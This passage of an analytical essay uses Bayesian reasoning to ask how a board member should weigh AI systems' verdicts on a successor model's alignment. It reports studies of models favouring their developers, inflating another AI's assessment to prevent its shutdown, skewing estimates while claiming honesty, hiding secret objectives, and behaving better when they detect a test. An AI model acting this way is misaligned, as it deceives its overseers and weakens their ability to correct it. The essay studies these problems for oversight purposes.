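A's developer hopes to release the successor, so it gains if the board member believes A's report. It gains more if she decides that A is a good alignment researcher in general, because A can then clear later models too. A may have no stake of its own (its statements about its motives are a separate kind of evidence), but the developer trained A, chose the test and decided which reports the board member would see.

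Goldman thinks that a novice with no other reason to prefer one expert may put more trust in the one without a conflict of interest. The conflict matters even if nobody lies. A person whom defence lawyers regularly hire as an expert witness needs to give strong testimony in one trial to keep her reputation for the next, and that can affect what she sincerely believes. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, adds that an expert is more likely than a stranger to know the truth, but a novice is less able to judge whether the expert's claims are plausible.

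A developer can get a distorted verdict even from honest AI reviewers. It can try several versions of a reviewer and show the board member only the first approval, much as researchers can keep submitting papers until one is accepted. If it can try five versions that err independently, and each approves 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 3 to 1.2. The developer's staff might sincerely believe they were fixing a faulty reviewer each time.

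### Drug studies and disclosure

In the cancer-drug study that Goldman cites, Friedberg and colleagues (1999) found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with company sponsors. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have paid mainly for research on drugs they already expected to do well. In the worst case, both groups studied equally good drugs, every unfavourable conclusion was deserved, and the non-profit reports missed none. The company-sponsored reports would then have criticised only 5 of every 38 drugs that deserved it, and a company-sponsored report without criticism would have a likelihood ratio of 38/33, or about 1.15, in favour of the drug not deserving any.

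*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks on a trial's methods, such as whether it was properly randomised, didn't explain the difference. So even if the board member found no fault with how A ran its honesty test, they could still have reason to worry about why the developer chose that test.

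Disclosing the developer's conflict of interest may not help much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the estimators didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it. One possible reason is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. An AI system may not react that way, but the people who write up its results might.

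### How far to discount an interested verdict

In the next example, a neutral source approves 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones, while a source with an interest in approval approves 98% of good systems and 85% of bad ones. The board member again starts at 20%.

| Verdict | If the system is good | If it is bad | Effect on her odds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source approves | 90% | 30% | multiplied by 3 | 43% |
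| Interested source approves | 98% | 85% | multiplied by 1.15 | 22% |
| Neutral source rejects | 10% | 70% | divided by 7 | 3.4% |
| Interested source rejects | 2% | 15% | divided by 7.5 | 3.2% |

The interested source's approval is almost worthless as evidence, but its rejection is slightly stronger evidence than the neutral source's. With these numbers, the interested source would reject only about 12% of the systems it reviewed, compared with 58% for the neutral source.

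She should therefore read the developer's documents mainly for the developer's admissions of fault. Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, which is easier to believe than a report of no such bias would have been. But a developer can admit a small fault to make the rest of a report look candid, so an admission is most useful when it concerns the question she has to decide.

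### When both experts have an interest

Goldman's rule works only if the experts differ. If A and B both came from the company that wants to release the successor, the company's interest would give her no reason to prefer either of them. In fact B comes from a competitor, which may gain if the release is late. Suppose B is as biased against the successor as the interested source above is in favour of it. B then rejects 98% of bad systems and 85% of good ones. B's rejection divides her odds by 1.15 and A's approval multiplies them by 1.15, so her probability returns to 20%.

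She would learn much more if B approved. B would approve 15% of good systems and 2% of bad ones, so its approval would multiply her odds that the system is good by 7.5, raising the probability from 20% to 65%.

Guerrero asks what a novice should do if all the experts have different interests from hers, which he thinks is often our situation. Goldman worries most about bias that affects a whole field, because it is hard for a novice to detect. For example, researchers who compete for funding may habitually overstate how well their evidence supports their findings, especially to outsiders. Every AI developer stands to gain if the public believes that AI systems can do alignment research. This shared interest could act like the shared flaws discussed earlier, so that even agreement between rivals on that point would be weaker evidence.

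### What is at stake for a developer

A favourable verdict can save a developer time and may help it raise money. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next advanced model from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment. A convincing report that alignment was already good enough could spare a developer such a delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would probably pay more for a company whose AI could safely do its own alignment research.

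A developer would have more to gain from a favourable safety finding if the law made permission to proceed depend on one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law that would tie the pace of AI development to safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), under the proposal the government could block models it considered unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors.

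A developer also has some reasons to want the truth. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would be liable for harm even if they had met every requirement. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. The board member can't assume the two pressures balance, because the income from a release starts immediately, while the harm may come later or fall mostly on other people.

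A developer that sets its own safety standard can also change it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In 2026, Anthropic also loosened its pledge to halt dangerous work, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There may be good reasons for such changes, but the board member should ask whether A's developer wrote down what would count as success before it saw A's results.

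### Developers that grade themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Anthropic put 26% of the work in August at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude did.

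A high figure advertises Claude to customers and investors, but it also strengthens the case for stricter rules. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, quotes the company's explanation that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing down. Because it isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want the figure to be high or low, a reader can't correct for the company's interest by subtracting a few points from the 26%.

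Anthropic stresses that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company believes others could reproduce the index with third-party validation. For instance, an outside team could have people and other developers' models rate a random sample of the same records, then compare the result with 26%. But even a perfectly accurate index, like OpenAI's figures on agent use, wouldn't measure how good the work is.

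A safety figure in the same release has a similar problem. A monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The block rate doesn't show whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed things. An outsider could begin to find out by reading a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed.

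### Swapping the beneficiary's name

A swap test can show whether a reviewer such as X responds to who benefits. A tester takes a report like A's and makes two copies that differ only in the name of the company that would gain from approval. X then judges each copy in a fresh session.

Suppose a tester does this with 100 reports, half sound and half with known flaws. X gives both copies the same verdict in 75 cases. In 20 cases it approves only the copy that names X's developer, and in 5 it approves only the copy that names a rival. If X had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one test in 250.

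The tester should also check whether the reports whose verdicts changed were sound or flawed. If all 25 were flawed, X would approve 15 more of the 50 flawed reports when its own developer stood to gain, which could raise its approval rate for them from 30% to 60%. If it approved 90% of sound reports either way, the likelihood ratio of its approval would fall from 3 to 1.5.

There is some evidence that names affect AI models' judgments. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked four widely used models to pair words with names, and the models overwhelmingly gave the positive words to themselves, their own companies and their own chief executives. The preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where the models often failed to identify themselves. When the researchers told one model that it was another, its preference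 shifted to the identity it had been given. Pairing words is very different from judging an alignment report, but the researchers also found the preference in tasks such as assessing job candidates. The board member should at least make sure that the tester gives X the same instructions as in the real review, including any that tell it what it is.

A swap test can miss bias. X may recognise its developer's products from details in the report, or realise that someone is testing it for bias. If X learned its optimism about honesty tests from its developer's own research, it will approve both copies and pass. A changed verdict isn't always a sign of bias either, because a reviewer might reasonably trust a company with a better safety record. Giving the same reports to reviewers from several developers would help. If they all trust one company more, the reason may be its record, but if each trusts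 its own developer more, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even with swap tests and better grading, a developer could still choose what to show. An evaluator inside the company can look at what the developer left out. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

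In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions the report's survey evidence because earlier METR research had found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. It also points out that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic's overall argument had missed. The board member needs a critical reader to look for similar gaps between the evidence and the conclusion in A's report.

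Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, who need access to do their work. An evaluator may therefore want to be invited back, much as Goldman's expert witness wants to be hired again.

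Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them, while six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He would still rather have them than not. Six people could probably examine one disputed claim like A's quite thoroughly, but they couldn't vouch for everything the developer does.

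OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November 2026, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to what its own researchers use, but only where an evaluation needs it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

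Some evaluators need approval to publish, including SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. If a developer can block publication, the board member should ask for a list of every review the developer has commissioned. Suppose the neutral source from the earlier table reviews a developer's systems, and the developer publishes every approval but withholds half of the rejections. The board member will see no report for 5% of good systems and 35% of bad ones. A missing report divides her odds that a system is good by 7, as a published rejection would, but only if she knows the review took place.

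### Audits required by law

Amodei's proposal would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. He welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but argues that the public would be at risk if even one company retreated from its commitments. He has an interest here too, because Anthropic already does some of what the law would demand, so compliance might cost it less than it would cost a rival that had not started.

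Compulsory audits stop the developer from skipping a review, but they don't make the auditor independent if the developer can still choose a lenient licensed firm. It would be safer for an agency to assign the auditor, set the fee and have the sole power to dismiss the auditor, even if the developer paid the fee.

The board member can get some of this protection without waiting for a law. Her board could itself choose the evaluator, agree on the fee and the right to publish before the work starts, and receive the findings before management can edit them. Directors who own shares in the company would still share some of the company's interest in the verdict.

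## What an AI system says about its own interests

The board member could ask A whether it has anything to gain from her decision. Its answer would be a self-report, which is anything an AI system says about its own values, motives or interests. The human interests Goldman had in mind, such as a fee or a shareholding, usually leave a record. A has no such record, so she first has to work out what might count as an interest for A.

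Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that scored well. A may therefore tend to write reports that please their readers, including the developer's managers, who would like to hear that deception is gone. It might also tend to avoid retraining, if a failed project would lead the developer to change it. And since A worked on the successor's training, it might favour a model that shares its own traits. This is at least somewhat plausible, since some models have inflated another AI system's assessment when an honest one would have led to a shutdown. A given system may have none of these tendencies, but each would produce a different pattern of errors, so a tester could look for them separately.

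| Possible interest | Verdict it would favour | What a tester could change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or a high score | Whatever the readers seem to want | Tell A that the readers expect the method to have failed and would welcome confirmation |
| Avoiding retraining | Whichever verdict leaves A as it is | Tell A that the developer will retrain it if the method worked |
| The traits of its successors | Approval of models that resemble A | Attach the same test results to a model with different traits |

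As in the swap test with company names, the evidence about deception stays the same throughout.

### A witness without a salary

A's developer might argue that A is more impartial than any human reviewer, because it has no salary, career or shares, and nobody can offer it a better job. If a novice should prefer the expert without a conflict of interest, she should apparently prefer A.

Having no salary does rule out some familiar motives. But a salary is a reason to doubt an expert only because it can make her opinion depend on something other than the truth, and training can do the same to an AI system. A salary can also be easier to allow for, because a board member can ask who pays a human reviewer, while even the AI system's developer may not know exactly which habits training rewarded.

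Some evidence suggests that AI systems favour their developers without being paid to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years and mention that she was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

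Some models treated the question as partly about the named company's prospects, which would be a legitimate reason for their answers to differ. So Betley and colleagues also asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models, and mentioned a company only through a tag in a tweet that the user quoted. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic's approach when the tweet tagged Anthropic. The lack of a salary therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality, although the GPT results suggest that this bias isn't inevitable.

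### Interests and dispositions

In the ordinary sense, someone has an interest in a verdict if it could leave them better or worse off. A disposition is only a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A spelling checker that always suggests American spellings has a disposition, but it has nothing to gain from those spellings being used.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat preferences purely as dispositions and take no position on whether AI systems have experiences or moral status. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model start work on the one it chose. In one experiment, the tasks were questions to answer, and all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. The average effect was 310 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means a model would pick the question with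 the unwelcome answer over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

The board member's question may well have an unwelcome answer. Unlike the models in the experiment, A can't choose another question, but the same tendency might lead it to write at length about the improved scores and briefly about what they don't show. Wang and colleagues also think many of the preferences they found, such as a dislike of tedious work, are hard to explain by what developers meant to train. They couldn't test this because they had no access to the models from before that training. If they are right, asking the developer what it rewarded won't reveal every disposition that could affect A's verdict.

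A bias makes an AI system's approval weaker evidence whether or not the system has anything at stake. Whether it has a stake matters more when someone tries to remove the bias. A bias that depends on a cue, such as the developer's name, should disappear when a tester removes the cue, whereas a system pursuing an outcome might find another way to bring it about or hide what it was doing.

Consistent preferences don't show that a system will pursue anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But according to Wang and colleagues, offering models their preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on how well the models worked.

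The distinction also affects what A's answer means, because a system strongly disposed to approve its developer's models could correctly say "I have no stake in this" in the ordinary sense of a stake.

### A declaration of having no stake

Developers train their systems to describe themselves in approved terms. If A claimed a personal stake in the company's releases, its developer would probably treat the claim as a fault and train it away. That training could change what A says about its motives without changing the motives, so a well-aligned system and a badly aligned one may give the same answer.

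Suppose 99% of well-aligned systems would tell the board member that they have no stake, and so would 95% of badly aligned ones. The declaration then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. If she began with a 50% probability that A is well aligned, the declaration would raise it to 51%. Asking again in a new session would add almost nothing, as with endorsements from copies.

With these numbers, a system's claim to have a stake would be rare but much stronger evidence. Only 1% of well-aligned systems would make the claim, against 5% of badly aligned ones, so it would divide her odds by five and lower the probability that the system is well aligned from 50% to 17%. The 5% is a guess, though, and better training in self-description could reduce it without improving any system's alignment. Well-aligned systems might also be more willing than badly aligned ones to admit a stake, in which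 case the claim would count in A's favour. An admission is easier to interpret as evidence about the particular verdict it accompanies than about the system's alignment.

### When an admission of bias is informative

An AI system's admission that it may have a conflict of interest is informative if the system makes it more often when its verdict is biased than when it isn't. If a system adds the admission to 90% of its biased verdicts and 90% of its unbiased ones, the admission doesn't change the odds that a verdict is biased, and readers can ignore it. If another system adds it to 30% of its biased verdicts and 2% of its unbiased ones, the admission multiplies those odds by 15. When that system doesn't make the admission, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.4.

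Betley and colleagues compared models' admissions of bias with their actual bias. A user asked each model for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

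In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest in its summarised reasoning. Qwen3.6 often reasoned openly that it should aim for the good cause. On the investment question, by contrast, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the answer. A reader can learn from such a remark that the answer may be biased, but not whether it is or by how much.

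These results don't show that GPT-5.6 is better at setting its values aside, since it may just care less about good causes. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tasks on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse. But A's report, like the giraffe estimate, depends on many small judgements. A has to decide how much each test result matters, and any of those decisions could shift the conclusion without looking unreasonable.

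An admission is most useful if the system volunteers it, if training would have discouraged it, and if it is specific enough to check. Suppose A wrote, "I may be overrating this honesty test because I designed it." A tester could ask A to rate the same test with someone else named as its designer. If A then rated it lower, the board member should rely less on A's original verdict, but she would have some reason to take A's later admissions seriously.

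She should also ask to see A's written reasoning, because models in the giraffe experiment mostly didn't mention bias in the answer itself. This may not help for long, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Comparing self-reports with choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies the distinction to language models and notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. Several experiments have since tested how well the two match.

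Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about the advice they give, such as whether they recommend thinking before acting. The statements were based on psychological questionnaires. The researchers also turned them into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and recorded what the models advised. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip and hasn't checked her savings. To compare this advice with the self-reports, they used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency.

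Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is hard to interpret by itself because a questionnaire score and a rate of impulsive advice aren't on the same scale. The stronger evidence is that the self-reports often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others. If self-reports about bias are no better, the board member can't use A's and B's statements about themselves to tell which is less biased.

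How closely a model's stated values match its choices also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs, then compared this ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

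For one large Llama model, the correlation between its stated values and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about its values, because this removed comparisons on which it had no firm view. When models could also give those answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them, because few definite choices remained. A developer that wanted to show that its system's self-reports are reliable could therefore choose the method that gives 0.7.

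Mahajan and colleagues also instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it. So the board member can't rely on an instruction to make A act as neutrally as it says it would.

Wang and colleagues object that Gu, Wang and Han's "revealed" choices were hypothetical, since the models only said what they would do. Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas were also hypothetical. The objection is weaker against Taubenfeld and colleagues, because chatbots give advice in ordinary use. None of these experiments tested whether a system can report its own bias about another model's alignment.

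### Can a system observe its own motives?

Even an honest system could be wrong about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded, meaning that the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the usual type of language model) only because its training taught it to say so. Likewise, A's claim to have no stake could be true but reflect only what A was trained to say.

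Lindsey tested whether a model's self-reports are grounded in its internal state by changing that state and asking the model about it. For example, he recorded the model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on ordinary text, and added the difference during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the Claude models he tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable injection strength and location, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable".

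Suppose A could notice a bias of its own as often as those models noticed a planted concept, and never reported a bias it didn't have. It would then sincerely deny being biased 80% of the time if it was biased and 100% of the time if it wasn't, so even a sincere denial would divide the odds of bias by only 1.25. Newer models may do better than the ones Lindsey tested, but a bias spread across many small judgements may be harder to notice than a single planted concept.

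In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal activity, the model claimed to have intended the word. The model seems to consult its internal state when it explains what it meant, which is some evidence of introspection. It also means someone who changes that state can make the explanation false.

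### Training a model to confess

Developers may be able to make self-reports more honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked, and in the rest it gave a right answer and confirmed it. They then gave the model longer tasks, such as planning a day trip. They also gave it secret instructions to do something else, such as send the user's location to an outsider, and to keep this confidential.

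Before the training, the model never admitted to a hidden objective, so its denials were no evidence that it lacked one. Afterwards, questioning it detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. It falsely confessed at most 1% of the time, so that score implies that it confessed in roughly 96% or 97% of the cases where it had a hidden objective. A denial by the trained model would therefore divide the odds that it had one by roughly 30. Follow-up questions also recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

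The same words went from worthless to strong evidence because someone had measured and changed how the model answers. But the hidden objectives were written instructions, which the model could read while it was being questioned. If A has a bias, it probably came from training, and A may be unable to describe it. The confession training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient in general. It followed its developer's instructions over a user's 61% of the time, down from 72%. The model may therefore have made some of its confessions because it was less likely to obey the order to keep quiet, rather than because it was more honest.

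A further experiment used questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training the model to admit mistakes it didn't believe it had made removed most of the benefit, while training it to report what it believed restored much of it. The method seems to teach a model to disclose what it believes, so it wouldn't help if A sincerely believed its optimism about honesty tests was justified.

Li and colleagues also asked the trained model about work the original model had done. The trained model was slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives and considerably worse at recovering the details, but still far better than the original. A's developer could train a copy of A this way and question it about A's report, without making A itself less obedient.

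### Behaviour that A didn't expect anyone to judge

The board member could compare A's self-report with what A does, but the comparison is informative only if A isn't behaving well because it recognizes a test. B raises this objection to the successor's honesty test, and it applies equally to any test of A. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that someone is testing it, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

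*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only models' ability to recognise a test, because measuring their tendency to act on that recognition is at an earlier stage. It cites an earlier study of nine leading models, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was equivalent to picking out the test 83% of the time when given one transcript from a test and one from real use, or 95% when the transcripts showed AI agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

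There is also direct evidence that awareness of being tested can hide bias. When Betley and colleagues told models that the giraffe question and others like it were part of an evaluation, the bias fell on average. A system that inferred this without being told might look more neutral than it would be when the board member used it.

Records of ordinary work are therefore better evidence than an interview. Suppose A claims that it judges its own training methods as strictly as other people's. An outsider could compare A's past assessments of both with later results, using assessments made before anyone planned to check them. If 90% of unbiased systems and 30% of biased ones would show no favouritism in such records, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of A being unbiased. In an obvious test, 75% of biased systems might show no favouritism, which would lower the ratio to 1.2.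 Where a test is unavoidable, the tester can use choices with no obviously approved answer, as Wang and colleagues did, so that a system that recognises the test has less idea how to look good.

Measurements of A's internal state could also support its self-report. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found internal activity that distinguished evaluation from real use in every model it studied. If researchers can read that signal in A, they can check whether A was treating a situation as a test when it behaved well. They could also look for internal activity that represents a benefit to the developer, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether A's verdict changes. If it did, and A still said that the developer's interests had no effect, the self-report would fail Lindsey's grounding condition.

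If neither changed, that would somewhat support A's claim, though the researchers might have found the wrong signal. The board member would need someone independent of the developer to do the work. METR's access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture, so an evaluator with similar access might be able to read A's past assessments but not take these measurements.

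## Weighing the three cues together in one case

The board member now has three cues to A's expertise: A holds a credential, nine AI systems vouch for it, and its developer has reviewed and approved it for alignment work. She wants to know how likely A is to be reliable on questions like the one A and B disagree on. Before considering the cues, she puts the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The nine endorsers vouch for A's reliability rather than for its report, so all three cues bear on the same hypothesis. All the figures are invented.

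If she makes the most favorable assumption about every cue, the credential has a likelihood ratio of 9, each endorsement 2.67 and the developer's approval 3. Nine independent endorsements have a combined ratio of about 6,800, and all three cues together have one of about 184,000. Her odds would then be 46,000 to 1, a probability of 99.998%. The intuition behind this is common. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to Bayesian reasoning, points out that people believe each of several witnesses more when the witnesses agree.

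Each figure is too high, for reasons given in the earlier sections. If the developer trained A for the test, the credential's ratio falls to 1.5. If a shared flaw would lead all nine endorsers to approve an unreliable system 20% of the time, their joint ratio can't exceed 5. The developer's interest in the verdict lowers the ratio for its approval to 1.15. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8.6, which yields a probability of 68%. This is an upper estimate because it uses the maximum ratio for the endorsements.

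### When one flaw could produce all three cues

Multiplying the corrected ratios still assumes that, among unreliable systems, having one cue doesn't make the others more likely. Suppose the developer's researchers believe that a good score on an honesty test proves honesty. They grade the credential's questions according to that belief, train A and its endorsers on documents that express it, and apply it again when they review A's work. A would then pass the credential's test, win every endorsement and gain the researchers' approval because it reasons about honesty tests the same way they and the endorsers do.

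If at least 20% of unreliable systems would collect all three cues in this way, the limit of 5 applies to the three cues together, and her probability can't rise above 56%. If the flaw produced the endorsements in 20% of unreliable systems but all three cues in only 16%, the limit would be 1/0.16, or 6.25, and her probability could reach 61%.

| Evidence counted | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability that A is reliable |
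|---|---|---|
| All cues at their best | about 184,000 | 99.998% |
| Each cue corrected, cues independent | 8.6 | 68% |
| One flaw behind all three cues | at most 5 | at most 56% |
| The same, with 100 more copies endorsing | at most 5 | at most 56% |
| The same, with one independent endorser | at most 13.3 | at most 77% |

The independent endorser in the last row has the same ratio as the others, 2.67, but the flaw doesn't affect it, so its ratio multiplies the odds at the limit. If it rejected A instead, the limit would fall to 26%. Such an endorser may be hard to find. In the studies of shared errors, a second model from a rival developer counted as 0.3 to 0.5 of an independent endorser, which here would raise the limit to between 63% and 67%.

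Signs of a shared flaw could also count directly against A. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a laboratory that tests a Roman pot for a trace element found in British clay. A few potteries add the element to every pot they make, wherever they are. After a long run of positive results, the most likely explanation is that the pot came from one of those potteries, so the results no longer show where it was made. But if 80% of such pots are British, the probability that this one is British settles at 80%, whatever it was at the start. In A's case, a developer that is too optimistic about honesty tests has probably trained A to be too optimistic about them, which would make A unreliable on the question she cares about. If she found good evidence of the flaw, her probability should fall below the 20% she started with.

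### Which assumptions matter most

When one flaw is behind all three cues, her answer depends on the starting probability and on $s$, the probability that an unreliable system would have all three. The table gives the highest probability she could reach.

| $s$ | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 56% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 83% | 95% |
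| 0.01 | 84% | 96% | 99% |

Starting at 50% instead of 20% has the same effect as cutting $s$ from 0.2 to 0.05, since both multiply her odds by four. A tester can roughly estimate $s$, but the starting probability is a judgement about systems like A. The published evidence gives her little reason to start high, because both AI agents in the trial with two unpublished research questions misinterpreted their own results. She should also avoid counting the developer's tests twice, by raising the starting probability for its good reputation for testing and then treating the tests as a credential.

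Improving a cue doesn't raise the limit if the flaw could still have produced that cue. If she learned that nobody had trained A for the credential's test, but the same researchers had marked it, the limit would still be 5. If an outside body that didn't share the developer's belief had set and marked the test, the credential's ratio would multiply the limit. Her probability could then reach 65% if the developer had trained A for the test and 92% if it hadn't. So in this example she would gain more from a well-made outside test that A couldn't prepare for than from another endorser.

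She can't get close to certainty without a very small $s$. To get from 20% to 95%, she needs a ratio of 76, which means that fewer than 1.3% of unreliable systems can collect all three cues. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would have to put about 230 systems known to be unreliable through the whole process and see none collect all three. Gunn and colleagues found the same difficulty with police line-ups. They assumed that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that 1% of line-ups were so badly run that witnesses picked the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95% probable. By their figures, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and is below 60% with ten.

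### The same checks for B

B's objection counts against A only as far as B is reliable, so the board member should weigh the evidence for B the same way she weighed the evidence for A. B's developer has an interest in the verdict too, and it could have trained B's endorsers to be as suspicious of honesty tests as B is. If B's cues look much like A's and she again starts at 20%, she can't put B above 56% either.

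Suppose that A and B are each 56% likely to be reliable, that a reliable system is right 90% of the time on such questions and an unreliable one 50%, and that the two err independently. They disagree about whether the honesty test supports A's conclusion, and she thinks yes and no equally likely before hearing from either. One of them must be wrong, and she has no reason to think it is A rather than B, so the probability that each is reliable falls from 56% to 45%. If she had assumed that B was right, the probability that A is reliable would have fallen to 20%.

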